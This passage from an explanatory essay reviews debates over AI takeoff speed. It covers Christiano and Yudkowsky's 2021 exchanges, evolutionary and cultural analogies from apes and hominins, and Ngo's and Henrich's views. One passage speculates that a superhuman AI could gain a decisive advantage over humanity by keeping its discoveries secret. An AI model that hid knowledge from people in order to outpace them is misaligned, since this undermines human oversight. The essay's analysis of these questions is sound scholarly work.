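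The main early criticism was *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger tristanm, who argues that selecting for a trait doesn't guarantee that the trait will improve smoothly. Evolution can only take small steps, so if it produced a rapid gain in intelligence, some small changes to a mind's design must make it much more intelligent. A search that always moves toward the greatest improvement in intelligence should be more likely to find those changes than a search for something else.

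Christiano's argument has a gap, because a technology can jump in usefulness even when people have long been trying to improve it. Armies had wanted bigger explosions for centuries, yet the first atomic bombs were more than a thousand times as powerful as any earlier bomb. Christiano later agreed that nuclear weapons were an exception, but said that there were excellent physical reasons to expect a jump in that case and that nobody had given a comparable reason for AI. Selecting for usefulness makes a jump in usefulness less likely, but how much less depends on the technology.

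*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* also doubts that AI researchers would select for intelligence directly, since they mostly work on narrow proxies for it, such as skill at a particular game. A system could then improve steadily on those proxies and suddenly on everything else, as apes did. This objection was stronger in 2018, when few people paid for general-purpose AI, than it is now that companies lose customers whenever a competitor's system is more useful. The post concludes that evolution is weak evidence for sudden progress and that the answer depends mostly on what we know about intelligence itself.

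One commenter on the post thought that if evolution could produce intelligence by accident while selecting for something else, people could too, especially if they were looking for it. Another defended the late-start version of Christiano's argument, but agreed that evolution then provides little evidence about AI in either direction. If so, the claim that evolution had a different target removes a reason to expect a fast takeoff but doesn't provide one to expect a gradual takeoff. Christiano based his case for a gradual takeoff on the record of other technologies, most of which improved step by step.

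According to Ngo, the argument had become influential by 2020 but had received disappointingly little engagement. When he asked other readers whether anyone had published a critique, one answered "No" and another could name only tristanm's post. Ngo called Christiano's argument the "changing selection pressures argument", and Issawiki's encyclopedia-style entry of the same name credits Christiano with making it first. Ngo found the argument plausible but far from fully convincing, partly because AI researchers might also overlook simple improvements for a long time.

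Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021 and objected that evolution's small step to humans was still evidence about which minds are possible. A survey written just before that exchange became public, *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?*, presented Christiano's argument as a notable response to the comparison between apes and humans. But its author worried that many of the evolutionary arguments on both sides had flimsy premises, and repeated the researcher Ben Garfinkel's warning that making large commitments on the basis of a few blog posts can be risky.

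## Was the human advantage in the brain or in accumulated culture?

Yudkowsky and Christiano both treat the rise of humans as a huge gain in ability, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from individual brains. Someone who grew up alone on an island would never invent calculus, and probably not even a decent bow. According to the accumulation claim, most of the gain came from knowledge that people built up over thousands of generations.

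The answer matters for AI because a species can only start accumulating knowledge once. If humans pulled ahead mainly by starting to do so, an AI trained on human text begins with much of that benefit, and there is less reason to expect it to make a similar jump. If instead each human brain is far better at solving problems than an ape's, a further improvement of the same kind might bring another large gain.

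### One-time gains

Yudkowsky discussed this objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Humans landed on the moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are far more humans, and they can talk to each other. The more of the moon landing we credit to numbers and communication, the less we can credit to better brains. He compared this to a portfolio of stocks and bonds that is known to have returned 20% last year, where the better the stocks did, the worse the bonds must have done.

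One reply is that brains and communication depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. But speech and writing might still have brought an enormous one-time gain by letting people build on each other's thinking. If humans have already made that gain, better brains won't bring it again.

Yudkowsky answered that humans might be only 1% of the way over the threshold, because people share what they know slowly and badly, whereas AIs might copy complete skills from one to another. He then considered the objection that going from no sharing to 1% might matter much more than going from 1% to 99%.

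His example was a constant population of a hundred million, whose success depends on the largest amount of thinking its members can combine. He gave no formula, but a simple one fits what he wrote. Suppose each of *N* minds does one unit of thinking and can use a fraction *c* of the thinking done by each of the others. Each mind can then draw on 1 + *c*(*N* − 1) units.

| Share of others' thinking that each mind can use | Units available among 1,000 minds | Units available among 100 million minds |
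| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 1 million |
| 99% | 990 | 99 million |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 million |

In the larger population of a hundred million minds, going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the total by a million, and going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99. A thousand minds that share 1% can outcompete a hundred million that share nothing, but even perfect telepathy wouldn't let them outcompete a hundred million that share 1%. On these assumptions, a small group of AIs could not outcompete humanity just by communicating better.

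The conclusion changes if there are many more AIs. Ten billion copies with perfect sharing could each draw on 10,000 times as much thinking as a person in the population of a hundred million that shares 1%. The example also ignores forgetting. If each generation keeps a fraction *p* of what the previous one knew and adds one unit of its own, knowledge levels off at 1/(1 − *p*) units. Keeping 1% instead of nothing raises the total from 1 to 1.01, while keeping 99% raises it to 100 and 99.9% to 1,000. In this version, almost all the gains come from the last improvements in memory and teaching, so a species that had just started to accumulate knowledge would have most of its gains ahead of it.

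Yudkowsky also asked why the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing if humans had already passed the important threshold. This is weak evidence, because the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries after Gutenberg, and China printed books for centuries before Europe did but did not industrialize first. But it suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge can still help long after people have begun to share it.

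He found it less plausible that humans had crossed a final threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can think about anything thinkable. Chimpanzees can't represent the number thirty-seven, and perhaps some people can't understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could follow instructions that simulate a great mathematician and still not understand the mathematics, so being able to carry out any computation doesn't mean being able to grasp any idea.

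Yudkowsky was willing to believe that hominins had crossed important thresholds, but "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones were in the past. He pointed out that people can't rewrite their own source code, move onto new hardware or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. These are good reasons to think that AI could surpass us, but they come from what computers can do and don't depend on how humans evolved. He also admitted that records of past growth can hardly confirm or rule out a one-time gain.

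### How genes and culture reinforce each other

The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who gave an influential account of cultural accumulation in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, thinks that culture and genes drove each other's evolution. Biologists call this theory gene–culture coevolution. Once a group knows how to cook, track animals and make tools, a child who learns well from others gains more from a large brain. Natural selection then favours better learners, who retain more knowledge, which makes learning more valuable still. In *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, Henrich and Tennie apply the theory to both species.

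This cycle is hard to start. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and if nobody nearby knows much, an animal does better to use its brain to solve problems alone than to learn from others. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich suggested that several things helped human ancestors overcome this obstacle two or three million years ago. The climate was changing fast enough to make instincts outdated, but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to remain useful. Our ancestors also lived on the ground and had free hands, and predators may have forced them into groups of perhaps a few hundred, which made it more likely that somebody nearby was doing something worth copying.

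If Henrich is right, human evolution crossed a real threshold, which explains why only one lineage did so. Other apes never met the conditions for the cycle to start, and hominins moved further ahead once it began. But the threshold depended on groups and climate as well as brains, so it is a poor model for a small change to the design of a single mind.

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from European explorers who got lost and starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. Henrich also cites South American farmers, who process bitter cassava in many steps to remove its cyanide. When people brought the plant to Africa without the full method, the cyanide slowly poisoned those who ate it. A clever newcomer would not easily discover the problem, because a quick rinse improves the taste and the remaining poison takes a long time to do harm.

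People can also preserve a good design without understanding it. Researchers asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania why they made their bows as they did. The hunters knew some of the mechanics, but not why the compression of the wood was important, and they had never tried other materials. Experience also matters, since hunters in foraging societies peak physically in their early twenties, but the best hunters are usually between 36 and 40.

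These cases show that people with similar brains can do very differently depending on what they have learned, but not that a chimpanzee with the same teachers would do as well as a human. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes since the 1930s, and some of the chimpanzees have learned signs, but none has learned a language as a child does. Access to human culture is therefore not enough without a brain that can absorb it.

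Henrich also pointed to Neanderthals, who had larger brains than ours. Ancient DNA suggests that they lived in very small groups. The people who replaced them may have been worse at solving problems individually, but had more people to learn from. Henrich told Patel that nobody knows exactly what gave these people the advantage. He also believes that human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years, perhaps because specialists no longer need to know everything. Other researchers dispute that brains have shrunk.

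### Apes and toddlers

If humans have more general intelligence than apes, even young children should do better than apes at most kinds of task, but if humans instead evolved special abilities for learning from each other, the children should do better mainly at social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school.

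Every participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two quantities or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social trials, children got about 74% right and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. Children did better than both on five of the six social tasks. On the physical tasks, chimpanzees were better than children at combining quantities and using a stick, while children were better at judging causes before they acted.

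This is good evidence that children who have barely begun to absorb their culture are already unusually good at learning from other people. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues attributed the adults' advantage to the culture that children absorb as they grow up, though a more powerful brain that matures slowly could produce the same results. Also, a human ran every test, and children may find it easier to learn from a member of their own species.

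The tests may also miss important differences in general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed largely as well as apes despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests can hardly distinguish a monkey or a raven from a chimpanzee, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that their physical reasoning is equally good.

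Even a reliable difference between living species would not show what caused the human jump. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* compares inferring the cause from such a difference to explaining the origin of chihuahuas by supposing that their wolf ancestors were unusually loyal. Chihuahuas became loyal as people bred them, and humans may likewise have become good at absorbing culture after something else had set them apart.

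The abilities to learn from others and to solve problems alone may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where wild orangutans are sociable, with ones from Borneo, where they are more solitary. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems, although both groups lived in similar conditions. This fits the idea that selection for social learning also improves individual learning, but the study compared only two species, which may differ for other reasons.

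People with the same teachers still differ greatly in what they can understand, so culture can't explain all the differences in ability. But culture does affect how well individuals think. Henrich told Patel that average IQ scores rose so much during the twentieth century that people in 1900 would average about 70 by modern standards. The rise was too fast for genes to explain. Henrich thinks IQ tests measure the abilities that modern institutions reward, and that herders in Namibia need different ones, such as finding their way across a landscape.

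Chimpanzees can also learn more from each other than researchers once thought. In a recent experiment with 110 chimpanzees in five groups, researchers taught one member of each group to solve a task with several steps. Another 28 chimpanzees then learned the solution, although none had worked it out during the previous three months, when they had all the necessary materials. This is some evidence that chimpanzees can acquire skills they would not invent alone, which is part of what cultural accumulation requires. But people devised the solution, and the chimpanzees did not improve it. Local traditions among wild apes also do not prove that the apes copy each other's actions, because computer simulations can produce the same patterns without copying.

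Changes to the brain were probably necessary for humans to accumulate knowledge, and that accumulated knowledge probably explains most of the present gap in technology between humans and chimpanzees. There may be no good answer to what percentage of the gap each explains. If ability is the product of learning capacity and available knowledge, and either is close to zero in chimpanzees, increasing only the other would achieve very little.

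### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo used the evolution of culture to test Christiano's argument that evolution had hardly been selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. He estimated a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue all the simple changes that would make their systems much more powerful.

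Ngo thought that chimpanzees already had good general cognitive and social skills, but lacked cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations for why no other species had acquired them:

- Advanced cultural skills may not be very useful to animals whose other abilities are below the human level. Ngo gave this a 40% chance of being the most important explanation.
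- Cultural skills may be useful, but selection may not favour them directly. He gave this 45%.
- They may be too complex for such animals to evolve. He gave this 15%.

Ngo suggested that gradual improvements in memory or attention could suddenly make culture much more useful. He imagined a skill passing from one animal to the next. If each copies it correctly with a probability of 90%, the skill lasts for an average of ten animals, including its inventor. At 95%, it lasts for 20, so halving the errors doubles the length of the chain. A commenter objected that some skills are harder to copy than others. Fishing may become easy to copy long before house-building does, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that his example was not conclusive, but thought that accurate copying would matter more when some skills depend on others.

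Selection might fail to favour culture because culture needs cooperation. Speech is useful only if someone listens, and listeners have to worry about lies. But many animals help their relatives, and language could have started within families. Ngo found it hard to explain why chimpanzees had evolved other kinds of cooperation but not an early form of culture, if early culture would have been even more useful. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees for useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

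The explanation based on complexity also favours a fast takeoff. Human infants learn languages remarkably well, an ability that may depend on many earlier improvements in general thinking. Similarly, an important ability could be out of reach for AI systems until they have several others, and then come quickly.

Commenters disagreed about which answer to the question about chimpanzees would support fast takeoff. One who thought a yes would support it asked why anyone should expect AI developers to find the right changes if only complicated ones would have worked.

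Ngo defined a simple change as one that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce. He also proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. If the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did, then evolution took an unusual route, whereas a similar jump would probably reflect something about minds. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

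### Would developers overlook something simple?

Christiano's argument also depends on developers noticing what evolution missed. Ngo doubted that they would, and asked whether anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could benefit chimpanzees so much. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks. Ngo expected Christiano to reply that such oversights rarely cause sudden jumps in technology, but thought AI differed from most technologies because researchers don't design its details by hand. They choose a training process, which adjusts the network in ways they don't fully understand.

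Steady growth in computing power will smooth out the effects of irregular discoveries if computing power and ideas are substitutes. But if they are complements, an overlooked idea that would have brought a modest gain on a small computer could bring an enormous one if found ten years later, with much more computing power available. Ngo thought AI had probably been moving towards complementarity, as researchers relied less on hand-coded knowledge and more on methods that use large amounts of computing.

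Developers might also reward systems for measurable results, because that is easier than rewarding general usefulness, so the abilities they care about most could still appear as side effects. Ngo's example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that learned to predict text and turned out to do many other tasks as well. But he noted that people can fill in for whatever an AI can't do, which makes partly capable systems useful earlier, whereas an animal with only half the abilities it needs would die.

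One commenter used Ngo's probabilities to argue that Christiano had only a 15% chance of being right (0.5 × 0.3), assuming that he needs a yes to both questions and that the answers are independent. Ngo, however, had moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. He explained that he was replying to a rebuttal of one piece of support for a broader argument, and that at each level he became less confident that the discussion was still about the right thing. His caution was reasonable, partly because the 15% figure also assumes that a no to either question supports fast takeoff, and the commenters disagreed about that.

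### AI that starts with human culture

*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* argues that AI developers don't face Henrich's start-up problem. Early apes had little culture to learn from, so selection hardly favoured the skills for learning it, and without those skills they produced little culture. Once hominins overcame this problem, selection for learning and the amount of culture to learn grew together. A language model, by contrast, has a vast amount of human writing to learn from at the start. Training always rewards it for using that writing better, and the amount available grows fairly slowly until AIs add a lot of knowledge themselves. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope makes the related point that most of what other animals learn is lost when they die.

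Early humans also built a culture that other apes could not join. The first AI that is slightly better than people at research, by contrast, will join a civilisation that already has laboratories, factories and billions of people, so it might resemble a brilliant new colleague more than a new species. To gain an advantage like the one humans have over chimpanzees, it would need either to add an enormous amount to human knowledge or to keep its discoveries secret.

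This is a strong objection to expecting the same jump again, but a fast takeoff could still happen in other ways. The ability to use human writing well might appear suddenly, as the cultural-intelligence post acknowledges. An AI might also get more out of human knowledge than any person can, for example by connecting results from fields whose specialists never talk to each other. And the argument that the supply of knowledge grows slowly no longer holds once AIs do much of the research, which is when a takeoff would matter most.

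In their interview, Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs able to do any job at a computer might gain as large an advantage over humans in social learning as humans gained over other primates. People spend about two decades teaching each child, whereas a company can copy a trained AI along with everything it has learned. Copies might also share what they learn without putting it into words, and their population could grow as fast as the supply of computers. Patel suggested that a firm could copy its best team a thousand times and assign the copies to different problems, which no company can do with human employees.

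In the earlier example, such AIs would increase both the number of minds and the portion of each other's thinking they can use. How much they gain depends on how they share what they learn. Copies that can only write reports for one another are much like human colleagues who read very fast. The difference from human culture is much greater if developers can combine what a million copies have learned into a single system.

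Henrich agreed that AI could greatly enlarge what he calls the collective brain, meaning all the people who can learn from each other, but he worried about copying too accurately. Many inventions began as mistakes in copying. Others came from chance meetings. Companies in Silicon Valley, for example, cite each other's patents more often when their employees visit the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad harvests also force human groups to try new things, and a method that works now may fail in ten years. Henrich thought that running many different versions of an AI might solve this last problem, though he said he had no strong opinions about these scenarios. His worry suggests that a million identical copies would contribute less than a million different minds, because two copies with the same idea add only one idea to what the group knows.

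## How did Yudkowsky and Christiano argue over chimpanzees in 2021?

On the afternoon of 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky read through *Takeoff speeds*, typing his objections on a Discord server as he went. Christiano joined late that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the transcript on 22 November (MIRI 2021). The two talked again on 20 and 21 September and in early November. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, joined the later September conversations and did much to clarify where they disagreed.

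### A small addition that generalises widely

Yudkowsky's central reply was that what evolution selects for doesn't affect which minds are possible. Natural selection adds relatively few genes at a time. Human ancestors had genes that had helped apes live as apes. Their descendants can do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which no ancestor practised, and there was no time to evolve separate genes for each. So, he argued, some fairly small addition to an ape brain must improve it at an enormous range of tasks at once. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people was enough to produce a mind that could eventually build a nuclear plant, with the help of later inventions that needed no new genes.

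Yudkowsky restated the small-change claim as a claim about design space, the range of possible minds. He wrote that somewhere in that space "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". If so, the small change exists even if Christiano is right about why evolution took so long to find it.

Christiano already accepted that simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at science, though this point is a good reply to anyone who thinks he had entirely explained away the jump to humans. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about when AI developers would find something similar. A design close to an ape's brain may be far from anything an AI company is building. Yudkowsky allowed that people might build other kinds of AI first, and that these might be around for a few years, but said this would not make humans any less possible.

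In a later conversation, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked why it should matter that most innovations have small effects. An algorithm that can do science as well as a person without enormous computing power is either within reach or not. The record of other innovations matters because nobody knows which is true, and the record is evidence about it. The existence of humans is also evidence. It shows that at least one such design is possible, but not how hard it is for engineers to find.

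Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano was arguing from ignorance. In his view, Christiano noted that evolution and engineers work differently, then went back to assuming smooth progress without saying how ability had depended on effort in hominins or how that relationship would change for AI. This criticism of the essay is fair, but Yudkowsky's own estimate of that relationship, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, relied on a reading of the fossil record that he himself had called hand-waving.

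### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Christiano expected a slightly worse AI to have slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky thought this failed to distinguish between the technology inside a system, how well the system thinks, and how much it changes the world. He argued that a project with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have much less than 95% of the intelligence of a project with all 20, and an even smaller share of the impact. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of humans' impact.

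Yudkowsky asked where to find a chimpanzee spaceship that gets 10% of the way to the moon, or an ape that can drive a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin existed, handled a tenth as many transactions as Bitcoin later did.

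These examples show that the inference from technology to effect can fail, but because Yudkowsky picked them, they don't show how often. Amazon is a weak case, since its rivals did badly partly because they had to compete with it. The first company to build a slightly worse AI would not be competing with a better one. The chimpanzee example avoids this problem, because chimpanzees had no spaceships even before humans appeared.

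Christiano answered that he had no strong view about shares of technology, and that his claim was about what systems can do. If an AI could take off in a day, he argued, then years earlier there would have been one that could take off in a month, and it would have done so. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might hardly work until its developers learned one particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it to happen to the best project in a well-funded field, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, had leapt ahead because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected investment in AI to be in the trillions of dollars by the time of takeoff, which would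 leave few problems so neglected.

Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending on a field does not always mean heavy spending on the approach that matters. His example was the Wright brothers, who built their aeroplane while the rest of the world spent far more on other ways of travelling. A few days later, Christiano pointed out that the first aeroplanes had to get much better before they were important, and that aviation became a large industry as they improved. Christiano's rule therefore depends on the early version being weak, and Yudkowsky needed a case where the neglected prototype is powerful as soon as it works.

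### The cheetah company

In November, Yudkowsky used human evolution to make such a case. He imagined a company that owns cheetahs, wants them to run faster, and can copy good ideas from other species, which natural selection can't do. He thought the company would study falcons and ignore hominins, because for millions of years intelligence didn't help hominins outrun cheetahs. Humans became faster than cheetahs only after they learned to build vehicles, and by then they were about to transform the planet.

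This answers Christiano's claim about selection better than the appeal to design space does. The cheetah company selects for what it finds useful, as Christiano expected AI developers to do. But it still misses the most important development, because general intelligence has to accumulate for a long time before it beats specialised abilities at anything the company pays for.

Christiano thought the story, in which robots correspond to cheetahs, left out the engineers who design the robots. He expected AI to start replacing those engineers well before it could take over the world. In his view, even a mediocre general AI would be extremely valuable for research, especially on AI. Evolution had no equivalent, because natural selection involves no engineers, so a moderately clever hominin could not help produce better cheetahs. This seems right, and it makes hominins a poor guide to how early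 general intelligence becomes profitable. But Christiano's argument also assumes that a mediocre AI can do a useful part of a researcher's job.

The two also disagreed about how useful human brains are without technology. Christiano thought an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body would beat an ordinary elephant in a fight, even without tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether much of Christiano's view depended on it. Neither had evidence, and Christiano said he would like to ask a zoologist.

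Christiano conceded that the extent to which one lineage, humans, came to dominate looked more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own. But he did not think this carried over to AI companies because, unlike competing species, they can raise money, hire one another's staff and form large coalitions.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky accepted part of Christiano's main argument. Evolution had not selected for generality in either chimpanzees or humans, so he agreed that the path to general intelligence should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it.

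His examples were GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Go, chess and many Atari games. He thought both had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". Neither was as smart as a chimpanzee, but each could handle a wider range of tasks than he would have expected from an animal at a similar stage. He attributed this to gradient descent, a training method that improves a network through many small adjustments and can absorb shallow patterns from data much faster than evolution can encode them in genes. He conceded that some technologies might produce partly general systems with partial effects, and that gradient descent had done this slightly more than evolution had, at least in models like GPT-3.

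He also found it very plausible that AI would first become general at a lower level of sophistication than a chimpanzee's brain, as Christiano had argued, but he denied that a gradual takeoff would follow. Developers could respond to an exciting result by giving the system a hundred times more computing power, whereas a hominin could not quickly grow a brain a hundred times larger. The system might also start with skills that no early hominin had, such as writing code.

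Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's forecast would come true only if somebody built an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build a better AI, and nobody found the more general kind during those four years. He said Christiano was treating this specific scenario as the default. The objection is strong against the four-year test, particularly since Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy. It is weaker against Christiano's broader view, in which AI helps build better AI throughout, though only a little at first.

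These concessions limit how much the comparison with apes supports Yudkowsky's position. It still shows that a deep kind of generality exists, but it can't show whether developers will first get years of useful, shallower systems, because that depends on how gradient descent works.

### Dinosaurs, elephants and brain size

On 21 September, Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his forecast would change if the human advantage came mainly from larger brains. He said that intelligence would then seem less dangerous, since evolution would have been getting predictable returns from more of the same brain material. Cotra had looked in his 2013 paper for a calculation of how fast humans should have evolved if brain size was the main change, but found only qualitative statements. Yudkowsky had no such calculation, but he made an argument about large animals.

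Yudkowsky argued that if adding neurons reliably made animals smarter, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long before hominins did, because a kilogram of extra brain is a smaller burden for a large animal than for a small one. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He concluded that hominins must have started with better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having.

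Christiano replied that birds get more intelligence out of less energy than primates do, so evolution evidently doesn't produce every improvement that an animal has the energy for. He added that brains had been growing faster and faster in both birds and primates well before humans appeared. If there was a threshold after which larger brains became worthwhile, he thought it came long before the split between humans and chimpanzees. He thought elephants might well have become highly intelligent within another hundred million years if primates had not done so first.

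Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an important innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but not for one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the second innovation in the same way, and said that 95% of what set hominins apart from dinosaurs should already have been present in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still expected many later genetic changes to the brain's circuitry, because he doubted that size alone would have brought such large gains. This position is weaker than his 2013 statement that the differences between humans and chimpanzees were almost certainly algorithmic.

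Christiano's position also became less distinct, because he thought size was the big difference but was willing to count improvements in organisation that normally come with a larger brain. He had been impressed that the effect of brain size among people roughly predicted the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which he put at four standard deviations, equivalent to an IQ of 40. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If brain volume typically varies by about 10% among people, a chimpanzee's brain is about 13 such steps smaller than average, and a correlation of 0.3 with IQ makes the predicted gap nearly four standard deviations. But this extends a weak correlation far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not scaled-down ones.

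By the end of this discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano accepted that both brain organisation and brain size had changed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and Yudkowsky said he was confused again about what they disagreed on.

### When did culture overtake evolution?

Christiano's most distinctive argument was about when AI would overtake people at the work of improving AI. If human researchers were doubling AI's abilities every year, and AI systems contributed slowly at first, he expected the systems to overtake people when they could produce a doubling in about a year. The next doublings might then take six months and three months. He asked why AI should overtake people only once it could produce a doubling in ten seconds. That, he said, would be like predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast, rather than that it would overtake genetic evolution when the two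 were equally fast.

Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominin history that was. He doubted that anyone could measure such speeds, even for AI. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, but there is no similar measure for hominins.

A week later Christiano gave a rough chronology in which brains were already changing remarkably fast millions of years ago, culture had become important by hundreds of thousands of years ago, and cultural change had sped up enormously by tens of thousands of years ago. Archaeology gives this some support. Hominins made broadly similar handaxes for more than a million years, so culture changed slowly for a very long time before it sped up. But nobody can express improvements in genes and in culture in the same units, so Yudkowsky's question has no precise answer.

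Even if there were a crossover, it might be brief. If AI does research at 1% of the human rate and its contribution doubles every year, it will match people in a little under seven years and do a hundred times as much in another seven. If it doubles every week, all of this takes three months. Christiano's reason to expect years was that people do most of the work of improving AI until the crossover, so AI should get better at research at roughly the pace people can manage. This is persuasive unless one modest improvement can take AI from contributing almost nothing to contributing a great deal.

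Yudkowsky thought that it could, and returned to his 2008 nuclear comparison. Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 is hugely different from one of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value in the first case and grows about 22,000-fold in the second.

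So a tiny change in design can matter enormously, but the growth that follows may still be slow, because with a factor only just above 1, doubling takes hundreds of generations:

| Multiplication factor | Generations needed to double |
| --- | --- |
| 0.999 | never doubles |
| 1.001 | 693 |
| 1.01 | 70 |
| 1.1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 |

If each generation of AI improvements took a day, doubling at a factor of 1.001 would take almost two years. If each took a second, doubling would take less than 12 minutes. A sudden takeoff requires either very short generations or developers overshooting the threshold of 1 by a wide margin. A factor that rises smoothly past 1 produces slow growth before fast growth, which is what Christiano expected.

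In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander doubted that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction worked at all. A chain reaction can die out because neutrons are lost, but an AI doesn't become less intelligent when its research fails. He argued that any AI that can keep improving itself is therefore above the threshold in some sense, and that the important question is how long each improvement takes. He also found it hard to believe that no AI could do two-thirds of AI research, since some laboratories probably have interns who do much of the work and a brilliant professor who solves the problems they can't.

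Yudkowsky also tried to infer a timescale from human history. In the last 10,000 years, people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. Ten thousand years is an instant in evolution, so he suggested that AI might be mediocre at improving itself only a month, or even an hour, before it was great at it. Alexander made a similar comparison, which he called forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years he allowed between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year.

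Like the cake-and-icing argument of 2013, both conversions assume that developers' lead over evolution stays constant. Yudkowsky's is also misleading because it judges the length of the last 10,000 years by the pace of genetic change, when progress in that period came mostly from culture.

After the debate, Alexander thought the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight. He noted that Yudkowsky wanted to reason about how AI works instead of trading analogies, yet kept bringing up chimpanzees. But in a small survey of other readers, the median answer moved toward Yudkowsky's view after the debate, from 5 to 7 on a scale where 1 was Christiano's view and 9 was Yudkowsky's.

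### Two years or two hours

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would not take off on its own, however long it ran. They also agreed that an AI that needed two years to take off would come before one that needed only two hours. They disagreed about whether the gap between the two AIs' arrivals would be more than two years.

Christiano thought the time an AI would need would fall fairly steadily, perhaps by half each year. At that rate, getting from two years to two hours would take about 13 years, so an AI that needed two years would have finished its takeoff long before anyone could build one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky thought developers might get from the first to the second in less than two years. Cotra said both expected the time to drop at some point from infinity to a finite number, which Yudkowsky expected to be fairly small and Christiano fairly large. Christiano said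 this was probably the main disagreement.

In November, Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence has a central part that starts to work only when enough pieces are in place. Even then, he said, progress might be slow, with people still pushing the system along, before it began to build on itself quickly. One reader compared this to a steam locomotive without its pistons, which goes only as fast as people can push it. Another replied that the first steam engines were weak, wasteful pumps, and that engineers had to improve them many times before one could move its own weight.

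The same question applies to hominins. People with brains like ours took about 300,000 years to reach the moon. Nobody knows whether *Homo erectus*, with its brain unchanged, would have got there in a few million years, which would fit Christiano's picture, or would have gone on making handaxes forever, which would fit Yudkowsky's.

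## How did compute-based forecasts use evolution?

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about how quickly AI would improve around the human level, but neither offered a model that others could rerun with their own assumptions. Cotra and Davidson, both at Open Philanthropy, built such models. They measured progress in computing power, so they used evolution in a new way, to estimate amounts of computation. Cotra estimated how much computation evolution had performed before it produced humans. Davidson used differences between animal brains to help estimate how much more computation it would take to get from fairly useful AI to AI that can do everything.

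### Cotra's biological anchors

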